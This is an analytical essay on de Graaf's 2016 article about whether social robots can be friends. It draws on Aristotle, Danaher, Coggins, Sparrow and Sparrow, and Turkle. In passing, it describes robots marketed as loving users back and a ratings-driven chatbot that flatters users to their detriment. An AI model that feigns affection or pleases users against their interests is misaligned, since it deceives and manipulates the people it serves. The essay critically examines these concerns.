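# Maartje de Graaf's "An Ethical Evaluation of Human–Robot Relationships" (2016)

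## The article, its question and its starting points

Maartje de Graaf's *An Ethical Evaluation of Human–Robot Relationships* (2016) is a journal article about the emotional bonds people form with social robots, which are machines that talk, gesture and respond in ways familiar from human interaction. De Graaf, a communication scientist, asks whether such a bond can contribute to a good life. She takes her ideas of a good life and of friendship from Aristotle.

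The International Journal of Social Robotics accepted the article on 17 June 2016 and published it online on 2 July. It is ten pages long (volume 8, pages 589–598), including nearly two pages for its 86 references. De Graaf argues from findings in psychology and human–robot interaction research, combined with ideas from the philosophy of technology, and reports no new data. The journal labelled the article "Continuing Education", whereas it had labelled Coeckelbergh's *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009), a philosophical paper that supplied much of her method, an "Original Paper". The more modest label fits her stated aim of fostering a discussion, although she also takes sides in that discussion, sometimes firmly.

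At the time, de Graaf was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and she had come to ethics from empirical research in people's homes. Her thesis, *Living with robots*, for which Twente awarded her a doctorate in June 2015, examines why people accept social robots at home and keep using them. In a related study, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots with users for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Opinions of the robot fell at first and rose later. The thesis reports that, before they had a robot, people were reluctant to bond with one and denied that they would, but after living with it, some of them acknowledged a relationship of some kind. According to a University of Twente news item on the thesis, *Dutch people not in favour of humanoid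 robots* (2015), de Graaf planned to spend the following year studying whether such relationships could add to users' psychological well-being.

De Graaf's *The ethics of human-robot relationships* (2015), a two-page first version of the ethical argument, came out that autumn in Windesheim Flevoland's *Conference Proceedings New Friends 2015* (2015). She wrote it for New Friends 2015, a conference on social robots in therapy and education held in Almere on 22 and 23 October. The paper already contains nearly all the verdicts of the longer article: nothing is intrinsically wrong with human–robot relationships, the complaint about deception oversimplifies, robots cannot be friends in Aristotle's sense, and accepting them as friends might degrade friendships between people. It lacks most of the support for these verdicts, including an account of what Aristotle meant by friendship and any discussion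 of how technologies shape conduct. De Graaf added both in 2016 and dropped a closing prediction that the deep issues of robot ethics would "come to an end" once robots were like us. The conclusions therefore came before much of the argument for them. Many philosophers work in that order, but it is a reason to check how well the added premises support the conclusions.

### Social robots and the question about them

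De Graaf defines a socially interactive robot, or social robot, as one that draws social responses from people because it follows the rules of behaviour they expect. She adds the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal's ideal that people should be able to understand the robot in human social terms, relate to it and empathise with it. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter by other authors, defines a social robot by its purpose, as one that its makers designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round the furniture meets neither definition. De Graaf's definition depends on how users respond, so a robot with a face and a voice would not qualify if nobody responded to it socially.

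De Graaf expects social robots to enter homes, schools, workplaces and eldercare, and she thinks they will need relationships with their users to do their jobs, such as improving an old person's health or teaching a child mathematics. She also expects them to arrive as soon as the technology allows, whatever ethicists think, so she wants to evaluate the relationships early. In the relationships she has in mind, a person feels something for a robot that feels nothing in return.

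### Aristotle on flourishing and friendship

The "good life" in de Graaf's question is Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle was looking for a highest good with three features: people want it for itself, they do not want it for the sake of anything further, and they want all other goods for its sake. To find it, he asked what is distinctive about human beings, and answered that they can guide themselves by reason. For him, flourishing means doing this well over a full life, which is a life of virtuous activity. Because flourishing is something a person does, someone could feel quite content and still not flourish.

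De Graaf connects this to positive psychology, which studies what makes ordinary lives more fulfilling. Within that field, she favours the view that happiness consists of objective factors, and she counts intimate relations and friendships among them.

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins his account of friendship with what people love, which is the good, the pleasant or the useful. De Graaf accordingly lists virtue, pleasure and utility as the three grounds of friendship. Friends must also wish each other well, and both must know that the goodwill is mutual. Two people who admire each other from a distance, each unaware of the other's regard, have goodwill but not friendship. Aristotle explicitly excludes lifeless things. Wine cannot return anyone's love, and it would be ridiculous to wish wine well, except in the sense of hoping that it keeps so that one can drink it.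 A robot without feelings seems at first to be excluded for the same reasons, and de Graaf has to explain how far it differs from the wine.

Flourishing, understood as virtuous activity, requires friends because much of that activity needs other people. A person cannot be generous or loyal alone. De Graaf relies here on the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who holds that people can most fully express their goodness toward and with close friends and family. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Aristotle himself thought that a friendless person would find few opportunities for virtue over a lifetime and would accomplish little of merit with them. De Graaf adds the idea of an extended self, which she takes from Sherman and the consumer researcher Russell Belk. People treat what they are attached to as part of who they are, so helping an intimate friend is also a way of looking after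 oneself. Belk's version covers places and possessions as well as people, so it could include robots. But that alone would not make a robot a friend, since a house can also be part of someone's sense of self.

### How technologies shape conduct

Before turning to robots and friendship, de Graaf sets out two premises. One is technical mediation, the idea that technologies help to shape what people do, perceive and value. She quotes the definition from *Morality in Design* (2008), a chapter by Verbeek, a philosopher at her own university. Verbeek builds on Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who held that designers anticipate how people will use a thing and build those expectations into it as a "script". De Graaf's example, also taken from Akrich and Latour, is the speed bump. Engineers put a ridge in the road, and drivers slow down to spare their shock absorbers, so part of the moral decision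 about how fast it is acceptable to drive is built into the road.

De Graaf rejects the older view that a technology is simply a means to an end. Under that view, an ethicist only has to check whether the purpose is acceptable and whether the device works safely. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, gives the example of a microwave oven, which could pass both checks and still change how its owner lives. Someone who gets one to prepare meals quickly can do so, but ends up regularly eating instant meals alone. De Graaf expects robots to have similar effects. A robot that enters a home or a care facility will change who does what there and who is responsible for what, and no safety test would detect those changes.

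Mediation is a sound reason to consider the effects of robots ethically, but it does not establish whether those effects are good. Verbeek points out that attempts to steer people's behaviour are not self-evidently justified. In *Morality in Design*, he discusses how an ultrasound scan during pregnancy may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment to the fetus.

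### Why people respond to robots socially

A social robot influences its owner mainly because the owner treats it as someone, whereas a speed bump influences drivers by jolting them. De Graaf's other premise is that people treat robots this way even when they know they are dealing with a machine. The background is the "media equation" of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found in the 1990s that a few social cues are enough for people to treat computers and televisions much as they treat other people.

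De Graaf thinks robots draw this response more strongly than screens do. They have bodies, so they share a room with the user and can hold a hand or clean the floor. Their cameras and microphones move with them, and they can keep up eye contact better than a character on a screen can. They also act autonomously, and people tend to read intentions into things that move by themselves. Speech, gestures and facial expressions raise expectations further, and a user who can talk with a robot starts to assume that it acts intentionally and understands the social situation. De Graaf concludes that dealing with a robot feels more like dealing with an animal or another person than like using a device, and she suggests that robots may form a new category of being.

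People respond socially to robots even when they know that robots are machines. De Graaf told the University of Twente that most people would agree that robots are programmed machines, but "seem to 'forget' this" while interacting with them. She also put "forget" in quotation marks in the article, and rightly, because a woman who thanks her robot has not necessarily come to believe anything false about it. If asked, she would probably say that it is a machine. De Graaf will need this point to answer the deception objection, the claim that robot companionship is wrong because its benefits depend on false beliefs.

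Part of the premise is true by definition, since de Graaf counts a robot as social only if it draws social responses. The empirical claims are that many existing robots meet this definition and that the response can grow into attachment. Her own research on these claims is more mixed than the article suggests. In *Living with robots*, only some users acknowledged a relationship, and not everyone appreciated the robot's social behaviour. Prospective users were more willing to accept a robot if they expected it to behave less sociably. People do tend to respond socially to robots, but this varies a good deal from person to person, and a momentary social response is much less than a bond.

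### Starting from the user's perception

De Graaf writes that people perceive social robots as social entities to a greater degree than the robots' technical capacities justify, and that even people who are fully aware of the robots' limits do so. She therefore "postulates" that an ethical assessment of human–robot relationships should start primarily from this perception.

The approach comes from Coeckelbergh, who was also at Twente and explains the reasoning more fully. Robot ethicists had mostly asked whether the machine could be conscious, whether it could bear responsibility and whether it should have rights. Answering such questions requires proof of inner states, which is hard to get, and meanwhile nobody examines the experience of the people who live with robots. Coeckelbergh argues that what a robot does to a person depends on how it appears to that person, not on what is "really"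 in its mind. He also thought ethicists were too occupied with things going wrong, so he asked whether it would be good to live with these robots even if everything went right.

De Graaf makes a descriptive claim, that people treat social robots as social beings, and a normative one, that ethics should start there. Researchers can test the first by observing people, but observation cannot establish the second. Gamblers, for example, often treat a slot machine as if it were due to pay out. Anyone writing on the ethics of gambling ought to know this, but would not conclude from it that the machine is due, or that the gambler's view should guide the assessment.

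A modest premise to connect the two claims would be that the ethics of a relationship largely concerns what it does to the people in it, and that what a robot does to people depends on how they perceive it. If so, an ethicist should look early and closely at users' perceptions. This is roughly Coeckelbergh's argument, and it is a good one, but it only establishes where to begin looking. Judging whether the effects are good still requires a standard, and Coeckelbergh has one. He holds that some ways of life are better than others, and he has drawn up criteria, inspired by Martha Nussbaum's work on human capabilities, that include health, imagination, affiliation and play. He also means his change of focus to complement the older questions about the robot, not to replace them.

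De Graaf sometimes needs a much stronger claim. Toward the end of the article she writes that since humans perceive and treat robots as social actors, robots "should be acknowledged as such". That follows only if the user's perception determines how everyone else ought to regard the robot, and she does not argue that it does. The stronger claim also fits poorly with the account of the good life she started from. Aristotelian flourishing consists of objective factors, and Aristotelian friendship requires goodwill that the other party actually returns. Someone who accepts those standards can begin with how a robot appears to its user, but must eventually ask whether that appearance is correct.

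De Graaf reaches three main conclusions. Robots can be companions but not friends in Aristotle's full sense. The deception objection is overstated, and nothing is intrinsically wrong with a one-sided bond with a robot. Such bonds may still harm relationships between people, either by replacing them or by lowering what people expect of a friend.

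## Reciprocity: can a robot be a companion or a friend?

De Graaf argues that robots can be companions but not friends in less than a page, plus a few sentences of her conclusion. In order, her steps are:

1. Perfect friendship, Aristotle's highest kind, holds between moral equals who enjoy each other's virtue and want what is good for the other for the other's own sake.
2. Nobody has settled whether robots can be the moral equals of people.
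3. An evaluation of human–robot bonds should therefore use a less demanding idea, companionship, which can be about as warm as friendship but requires only a wish for company.
4. People want the company of social robots and form one-sided bonds with them, so robots can be companions.
5. From the user's side, friendship might require only that the user perceives goodwill and affection in the robot, and that the robot helps the user to exercise virtue and achieve happiness.
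6. Users do feel that robots reciprocate, and people tend to credit anything that consistently behaves well with good character. Robots could therefore have "virtual virtue" and contribute to a good life.
7. Robots nevertheless cannot be Aristotelian friends, because they "genuinely lack mutuality and reciprocity", even when users perceive both.

De Graaf's argument that a robot can be a companion is sound, but it establishes little. Her definition requires only that the user want company, so someone alone at home who leaves the radio on has a companion of a sort. De Graaf could answer that people experience a robot, unlike a radio, as a social being, but this shows only that the user responds to it more strongly. In ordinary speech, a companion is usually someone who is glad to be there too, which her definition does not require.

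When de Graaf reopens the question of friendship, she takes two views that cannot both be true of the same relationship. The first is that perceived goodwill is enough, so a robot that convincingly seemed to care would be a friend even though it has no goodwill. The second, which she holds in her conclusion, is that friendship requires actual goodwill, so perceived goodwill alone never amounts to friendship. She does not say which view she gives up. Both the idea of virtual virtue and the denial of reciprocity come from Coeckelbergh's chapter *Care Robots, Virtual Virtue, and the Best Possible Life* (2012), which she cites for each.

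De Graaf introduces the user's-side definition with an "if", and she concludes from it that robots could contribute to a good life, not that they are friends. The most consistent reading is that she is answering two different questions. What a bond does for the user depends largely on how the robot appears to that user, but whether the bond is a friendship also depends on what the robot is actually like. An old man might talk more and eat better because his robot seems pleased to see him, and those benefits would be real even though the robot feels no pleasure.

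This reading requires setting aside one sentence, in which de Graaf infers from virtual virtue that people should no longer perceive robots as just machines that follow algorithms. Here she again moves without argument from how users see robots to how everyone should see them. The reading also leaves open how far users can exercise virtue towards a robot, since their own virtue has to be real and not just apparent. A person can practise patience on a robot that keeps mishearing, but it is harder to see how anyone could be generous to it, because nothing given to a robot without feelings does it any good.

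De Graaf could have reached her conclusion without the step about moral equality. Aristotle requires friends to wish each other well, even in friendships for pleasure or use. De Graaf accepts that existing robots have no feelings. If it follows that they don't wish anyone well, they fail this requirement, whatever their moral standing.

### The evidence that users feel reciprocity

De Graaf cites three studies, two of them her own, for perceived reciprocity, a user's sense that the robot returns affection or goodwill. In *Sharing a life with Harvey*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and Klamer (2015) put a health-promotion robot in older people's homes for three ten-day periods and analysed the content of interviews. They found that the older people were willing to interact socially with the robot, and that familiarity made them think it more useful. (An earlier study, *Adventures of Harvey*, had three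 participants, who each spent ten days with a robot called Nabaztag.) The second study is the long-term trial of 70 home robots. The third, by Lammer, Huber, Weiss and Vincze (2014), concerned "mutual care", the idea behind a care robot called Hobbit, and examined how older adults react when they have to help their robot. Interviews with people who live with a robot can show that feelings of reciprocity occur, but they are a poor guide to how common those feelings are.

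None of these studies could show that robots reciprocate. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Designers give social robots eye contact and prompt, friendly replies, which make people feel liked whether or not the robot likes them. If a robot asks its owner for help and then thanks her, she may well feel that they look after each other, but she would feel the same if the thanks were a recording. The University of Twente also quotes de Graaf as saying that people care for a robot as they would for a family member, but this is evidence only of what users give, which nobody disputes.

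Her evidence that users flourish around robots is similarly limited. She cites a review of whether older people accept healthcare robots and a study of how robot seals affected care house residents psychologically and physiologically. Feeling better is valuable, but it isn't enough to count as flourishing in Aristotle's sense.

### The performance argument

If users cannot tell from a robot's behaviour that it cares about them, a defender of robot friendship can ask whether people can tell this about one another. De Graaf raises this question by drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) compares everyday encounters to acting on a stage. A waiter who dreads his customers smiles at them much as a waiter who likes them does, and the customers respond to both in the same way. De Graaf writes that performance is the currency of all human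 social relationships, and that robots will now perform too. She uses this argument to answer the charge that robot companionship rests on deceit, but a few lines later she concludes that a robot that acts like a friend could not really be one.

The philosopher John Danaher goes further. He published an early version of his argument in 2017 with the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. One of his examples is Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot lost in Iraq, for which soldiers held a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. Danaher lists four conditions that philosophers often set for Aristotelian friendship:

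- mutuality, meaning that the friends share values and interests
- authenticity, meaning that they present themselves as they are
- equality between them
- diversity, meaning that they deal with each other in varied circumstances

Critics say that a machine without an inner life fails at least the conditions of mutuality and authenticity. Danaher replies that nobody has access to a human friend's inner life either. He argues that people judge friendship by outward behavior, so a robot whose behavior matched a human friend's would qualify as a friend. He admits that this is "a tough sell" and falls back on the claim that people can have friendships of utility or pleasure with robots. In his view, such friendships need not be mutual.

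Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, defends the stronger claim that robots can plausibly be virtue friends, his term for perfect friends. He argues that mutuality and authenticity come down to "certain consistent performances", meaning that friends say and do things that suggest shared interests and rarely do anything that suggests ulterior ones. As *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reconstructs the reasoning, we can attribute these qualities to people only on the basis of their behaviour, so it would be arbitrary to withhold them from robots that behave the same way. On equality and diversity, Danaher points out that human friends also differ in their abilities and share only parts of their lives.

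Danaher is right that behaviour is people's evidence of goodwill, but the goodwill can still be something separate from the behaviour. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, describe a con artist who spends months having pleasant meetings with a victim in order to rob them later. Danaher could reply that the robbery makes the behaviour inconsistent. But if the con artist dies the day before the robbery, the behaviour was consistent to the end, and the victim was still wrong to think of the con artist as a friend. It is also not arbitrary to treat robots differently from people. Someone who knows that her own friendliness usually comes from liking others has some reason to think the same of her neighbour, but much less reason to think it of a machine that a company built to seem friendly.

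Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, supports robot friendship but finds Danaher's conditions too easy to meet. An iPhone is better than its owner at some things and worse at others, and it goes everywhere with her, so it seems to satisfy Danaher's relaxed versions of equality and diversity. Alexa, the voice assistant on Ryland's phone, will discuss dinosaurs for as long as she likes without sounding bored, but this does not make it a friend or show that it is interested in dinosaurs. Danaher could require a wider range of behaviour, including starting conversations. Ryland thought in 2021 that few if any robots would meet that standard. Conversational AI has since improved enough to weaken this reply, so a defender of de Graaf would do better to question whether performance is the right test.

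### Coggins's reply

In *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, which grew out of a thesis chapter (Coggins, 2024), Coggins (2025) questions the performance argument using the sociology it relies on. Goffman never thought people perform all the time. Actors go backstage, and waiters stop smiling when they take a break. Coggins thinks Goffman implies that time with friends does not centre on performance, but concedes that Goffman does not discuss this directly. Coggins therefore builds the case on passing, which Goffman and his successors did study.

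People pass when they belong to a group that faces discrimination but present themselves as members of one that does not. They have to control what others learn about their lives, since a remark about an ex-boyfriend or a glimpse of an artificial limb can give them away. Coggins imagines a gay man who passes as straight at the office because he suffered discrimination in an earlier job. He often has lunch with a colleague who has shown respect for gay people, and one day he tells him that he is gay. To do so, he has to stop performing. The colleague understands what the disclosure means and keeps the secret. The two are now friends, or have at least taken a step that can lead to friendship.

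Coggins believes that all friendships begin in this way, usually with less at stake. Someone might mention a strained relationship with their parents, a past addiction or an unfashionable hobby. The fact must be true and something the person does not tell everyone. Such a disclosure is necessary for friendship but not sufficient, because the listener may react badly or the two may turn out to have little in common. A robot cannot make such a disclosure because it has not lived through anything, so whatever it confides is fiction. It can at best play a friend, since it can never step out of character.

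Coggins also raises two objections about privacy. Most social robots send what they hear to their manufacturers, who may use or sell it. Calling such a robot a friend excuses surveillance and suggests that human friends may pass on secrets without harming the friendship. The second objection applies even to a robot that sends nothing. Its friendly manner encourages the user to risk confiding in it, as she would in a friend, but nobody is there to appreciate the risk or to care about her. Coggins regards this as a breach of privacy because people deserve to share their private lives only with people they choose who love or like them.

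This is a persuasive correction to the use of Goffman. Even if every waiter performs, it does not follow that friendship is a performance. The proposed condition is less convincing. Two people who grew up next door to each other may be close friends without having disclosed anything, because each already knew the other's history. A robot also has a history of a kind, and could truthfully report where it was built, which motor failed last winter and which family owned it before. Coggins would have to answer that this does not count because the robot experienced none of it. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on the familiar premise that robots have no inner life, which Danaher thinks does not matter.

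The argument against friendship is consistent with de Graaf's conclusion and may even support it, since she also denies that robots can be friends in the full sense. It does count against her claim that performance is the currency of *all* human relationships, but she could weaken "all" to "many" with little harm to her argument. The privacy objections apply to her view more directly, because people confide in companions as well as in friends. The surveillance objection holds even for a user who never forgets that she is talking to a machine. De Graaf warns that companies may exploit users' emotional dependence on robots, but she sets misplaced trust aside as "yet another discussion". The objection about confiding in a robot that cannot care is weaker against her, at least for users who know what they are talking to, since people have long confided in diaries without expecting to be liked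 in return.

### Opposed readings of the article

Coggins lists de Graaf with Coeckelbergh and Danaher among those who think that a robot can accurately be called a friend if it convincingly behaves like one. Weijers and Munn list her among those who deny that humans and AI can be genuine friends. They quote both her remark that users feel reciprocity and her later denial that robots have it, and they are plainly right about her conclusion. Coggins's reading is understandable, because de Graaf's passages on performance and virtual virtue resemble Danaher's position, and Danaher cites her alongside Goffman for the idea of consistent performances. But de Graaf uses those passages as premises and does not draw Danaher's conclusion from them.

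Weijers and Munn go beyond what de Graaf says when they explain her denial by the robots' lack of *feelings*. She refers to mutuality and reciprocity, which might also be missing because a robot has no intentions towards anyone. The difference matters for Weijers and Munn's theory, which separates wishing someone well from having feelings.

Danaher, Coggins, and Weijers and Munn all cite de Graaf's article. Ryland's paper shares only its subject, and mentions de Graaf, with her name misspelt, in a quotation from Danaher. Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, counted 266 users of the reference manager Mendeley who had saved the article, and in January 2022 gave it an attention score of 40, against an average of 9.3 for the journal. De Graaf's conference version has been downloaded 1,483 times from Twente's repository. These figures measure interest rather than influence on later arguments.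 For related work, the database Scopus lists 258 citations of the Harvey study and 105 of *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*.

### Friendship on easier terms

Readers who find Aristotle's standard too high may suspect that de Graaf's denial depends on it. Weijers and Munn offer a much lower standard, under which two parties are friends if they have positive intentions toward each other and their interactions are mostly rewarding. A positive intention is a desire that good things happen to the other, and it need not come with any emotion. Two colleagues who wish each other well but do not enjoy each other's company are not friends, because they fail the second condition.

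Weijers and Munn leave out emotion because they think feelings matter in friendship only as a sign, and an unreliable one, of caring intentions and behaviour. A very emotional friend may be too distraught to help after a bereavement, while a calmer one helps. If friendship required feelings such as love, people with depersonalisation disorder, who often cannot feel love, would be incapable of it, which they find unacceptable. In their conference slides, they distinguish their view from Danaher's view that only displays matter. They require the intention behind the behaviour to be real, so the con artist is not a friend.

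Weijers and Munn conclude that some people are already friends with AI. Their main example is Replika, a chatbot that adapts to its user and that its developers programmed to benefit users. They hold that a machine with someone's good among its goals is functionally no different from a friend who wishes that person well. They answer the objection that programmed goodwill does not count by arguing that genes and upbringing have programmed human preferences too.

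The reply is fair, but it leaves open what the machine's goal is. Weijers and Munn themselves describe how a chatbot could use signs of enjoyment and users' ratings to become a better conversational partner. A system that pursues high ratings will often please its user, but unlike a friend, it would keep pleasing her in ways that were bad for her if she rated them highly. To show that a chatbot or robot has positive intentions, we would have to know what its makers trained it to pursue, and we can't learn that from user satisfaction, even across thousands of users.

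Ryland treats friendship as a matter of degree. It requires mutual goodwill, and empathy, shared activities, equality and the other traditional conditions strengthen it but aren't necessary. She counts a work friend with whom she shares only goodwill and after-work drinks as a genuine friend, though a weaker one than an old friend with whom she also shares empathy and special duties. Current robots can share some activities, so on this view people can already have weak but genuine friendships with them. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, keeps mutual love and mutual recognition as necessary conditions and calls some human–robot relationships quasi-friendships.

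Both of the easier standards still require mutual goodwill, so de Graaf's denial depends on whether robots can wish anyone well, not on Aristotle's demand for moral equality. Ryland answers that designers program social robots not to harm people, and that the common picture of hostile robots comes from dystopian fiction. But a lack of ill will is not the same as goodwill. An iPhone has no wish to harm its owner either, so if a lack of hostility is enough to meet Ryland's threshold, the phone she used as a counterexample to Danaher meets it too.

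## Deception, Turkle's critique and the effect on human relationships

Some critics object to robots that make people feel cared for, because the robots cannot wish anyone well. Philosopher Robert Sparrow and aged care consultant Linda Sparrow argue in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that it is unethical to use robots as companions for older people, even if the robots make them happy.

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that someone caring for a friend may wipe away her tears or cry with her, and that these responses make sense because both people can suffer and will die. A machine that does not share or understand these frailties cannot respond as a carer should. They grant that if robots became capable of real affection, there would presumably be nothing wrong with substituting them for people. Until then, they argue, anyone who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, whether through a conscious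 belief or an unconscious reaction.

They give two reasons why the mistake matters. First, people have a duty to see the world as it is, so failing to do so is a moral failure, though a minor one. Second, and more importantly, people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. Most would refuse to move into a virtual reality machine that gave them convincing experiences of a better life. A widow who wants a friend and gets the illusion of one does not have what she wanted, however happy she feels. On this view, the illusion harms her, and whoever arranges it is manipulating her, even if they want to make her happy.

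The objection applies only to users with false beliefs. In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow accept that someone might enjoy a robot without any illusions. They compare this to having a pleasant, interesting view from the window, and doubt that it would improve anyone's well-being much or for long. This is an empirical claim, and without it the objection does not rule out robot companions for people who have no illusions about them.

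De Graaf reports the duty to see the world accurately but omits the word "minor" and the more important reason, so some of her replies do not address that reason.

### De Graaf's replies

People can act as if something is real while knowing that it is not. De Graaf takes this point partly from Coeckelbergh, who notes that healthy people in virtual worlds know that the others they meet there are not real. Children do much the same with dolls. If a user enjoys a robot in this way, her enjoyment does not depend on a false belief. But De Graaf also cites Severson and Carlson, who think it is still unclear whether people believe in a robot's feelings or only imagine them. The difference between believing and imagining may become less clear as robots improve.

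In *Alone Together*, Sherry Turkle (2011), a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, describes giving a robotic doll called My Real Baby to Andy, a lonely 76-year-old in a nursing home. Andy assured the researchers that he knew it was a toy and not really alive. He also gave it its bottle, told it he loved it and asked whether it loved him. After three months he renamed it after his ex-wife and talked to it about their divorce, which he found a relief. Andy's stated beliefs were accurate, and he got much more from the doll than he would have got from a pleasant view. His case supports de Graaf, unless his comfort came from a belief he would not have admitted to.

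Explaining how a robot works does not resolve the concern about deception either. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) describes a study in which thirty children aged 5 to 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot. Its main developer then showed each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Turkle concludes that people judge by behaviour and overlook what lies behind it. The children's return to Cog does not establish this, however, since they would have done the same if they were only playing.

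De Graaf also replies that people mislead each other. They hide their emotions to protect someone's feelings or keep the peace, and most of us find this acceptable. She is right that misleading someone is not always wrong, but a nurse who hides her impatience to spare a patient's feelings does care about those feelings, so the patient who thinks she is kind is mostly right. A patient who thinks a robot is kind is mistaken, because the robot doesn't care about the patient at all. De Graaf's appeal to performance in human relationships has the same weakness.

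She also follows Coeckelbergh in holding that intended deception is morally worse than unintended deception, so a person who deceives us acts worse than a robot that does. But Sparrow and Sparrow accuse the people who design the robot and place it in a care home, and those people do have intentions. De Graaf herself writes that virtual virtue requires designers "to create the illusion of virtue". Some sellers go further. According to UBC Arts' *When robots promise love*, researchers who examined manufacturers' descriptions of their robots found some that were cautious and accurate, but also a website stating that the robot "loves you back".

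De Graaf's last and broadest reply is that there is no problem as long as users feel well served by a robot and are satisfied with its behaviour. She therefore separates the question of whether these relationships add to a good life from that of deception, "at least for now", and leaves misplaced trust for another discussion. Unlike the point about acting as if, this reply would also cover users with false beliefs. It holds only if satisfaction is enough, which Sparrow and Sparrow deny with their example of a virtual reality machine. It also conflicts with her own view that happiness consists of objective factors.

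### Two contented residents

Suppose that Joan and Mary live in the same care home and spend their afternoons with a robot that tells them it loves them. Joan is pretending that the robot loves her, while Mary believes it does. They are equally content and would give the robot the same score on a questionnaire, so by the satisfaction standard there is no problem in either case.

Yet Joan gets the game and comfort she wants, while Mary wants to be loved and is not. If a nurse explained the robot to them, Joan would learn nothing new, but Mary might be heartbroken. Mary might also tell the robot, but not the nurse, about a pain in her chest, because she assumes that someone who loves her will get help. This misplaced trust is what makes Mary's situation more dangerous than Joan's, but de Graaf has set it aside.

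Hornsby makes the same distinction. She calls users delusional if they have a certain kind of belief that they are friends with a robot, and says that those who only imagine it are playing a game of friendship. The two cases raise different ethical concerns, but she argues that neither is inherently bad and that both may be of significant value to some people. This supports de Graaf's conclusion that nothing is intrinsically wrong with such bonds, without making satisfaction the test. However, Hornsby thinks these relationships are less valuable than human friendships and unwelcome in an ideal human life.

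Care-home staff could apply this distinction by introducing the robot as a machine, never telling residents that it loves them, and asking them now and then what they think it is. The distinction would be harder to apply to Andy, who called his doll a toy but asked for its love, or to a resident with dementia whose beliefs change from day to day.

### Turkle's case

Turkle objects that robots lack authenticity. In a passage quoted by the blog Cyborgology, she defines this as the ability to put oneself in another's place because of shared human experiences, such as having a family and knowing loss. No robot has had these experiences, however well it performs, so her objection applies even when nobody is fooled.

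Turkle developed the argument during several years of research in Massachusetts nursing homes. Miriam, who was 72, found comfort in confiding in Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal. Turkle writes that Paro "took care of" Miriam's desire to tell her story, but did not care about her or the story. At the 2005 symposium "Caring Machines", some participants told Turkle that they used "caring" to mean only behaviour. One physician compared such care to a machine that cuts toenails. Turkle fears that people will come to regard the performance of care as care enough, especially for those who already receive little attention.

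A companion robot like Paro could change how families and staff behave even if the resident is happy. Tim, whose mother used to sit all day staring at a wall, told Turkle that Paro made it "easier to walk out that door". Turkle asks by what standard his mother was less alone. Tim still visited several times a week, so his story shows a temptation to withdraw rather than an actual loss of contact. But a standard based only on the user's satisfaction would miss such a loss if it happened.

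Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*, which Hachette Book Group lists for publication on 29 September 2026, extends her critique to chatbots. Cooperman's (2026) essay on the book, also titled *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her claim that a program deceives whenever it says "I", which she calls the original sin of artificial intimacy. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), Turkle said that when you get up from a conversation with ChatGPT, it does not care whether you cook pasta or kill yourself. She thinks robotic toys and companions, from Tamagotchis to Paro, prepared people for relationships with chatbots by teaching them to love what they nurture.

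The step from robots to chatbots is bigger than that suggests. Andy grew attached to a doll that needed feeding, whereas chatbots, according to the summary in MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy*, are always available to listen and "ask for nothing in return". The idea that people love what they nurture does not explain why they love something that needs no nurturing. Turkle's explanation for chatbots is that they soothe and affirm whoever is talking to them. That may well be right, but it is a different mechanism, and the evidence from nursing homes does not directly test it.

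One of Turkle's own experiences fits both her view and de Graaf's. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) describes how Turkle's research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play her mother, who died in 1968. Turkle found its words sentimental and full of clichés, and she knew that her mother was not speaking. Still, she could not stop watching the screen and asked the program why her mother had left her father. As de Graaf would predict, Turkle responded without believing anything false, but knowing the truth did little to weaken the program's effect on her.

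PJ Patella-Rey, writing on Cyborgology, accuses Turkle of picking anecdotes and ignoring more systematic research. He also finds that the meaning of "authenticity" shifts in *Alone Together* from empathy to being oneself without performing, and suspects that the word takes the place of an argument, since everyone already assumes that the inauthentic is bad. This second criticism is a good reason to side with de Graaf against Turkle's complaint about authenticity. A robot's lack of empathy does not by itself make an hour spent with it bad for anyone, though this does not address Turkle's predictions about what many such hours do to people.

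### The worries de Graaf shares

De Graaf, citing Turkle, warns that people who share their feelings with robots may get used to the machines' reduced emotional range, and that people may start striving for "perfect" relationships. She thinks people's social skills may decline and that they may become less willing to deal with the complexity of real relationships. She also fears that technology in eldercare could end visits from human carers.

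None of this contradicts de Graaf's claim that the bonds are not intrinsically wrong, because something can have bad effects without being wrong in itself. It fits less well with her claim that performance is the currency of all human relationships. If performance were all that mattered, a robot that performed better than a friend would be an improvement. To explain what people would lose, she needs to identify something that human relationships have and relationships with robots lack.

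Sparrow and Sparrow argue that other people, and even pets, have needs of their own, so they make unpredictable and often inconvenient demands, and that this is part of what makes relationships with them rewarding. A robot that demands nothing will not hold its owner's interest for long, but one that its owner cannot pause or switch off loses much of its advantage over a pet. Turkle, in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, calls the inconvenience of dealing with others "friction" and thinks that people learn to understand each other by putting up with it. Someone used to a companion without friction may find people tiresome. As she told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver."

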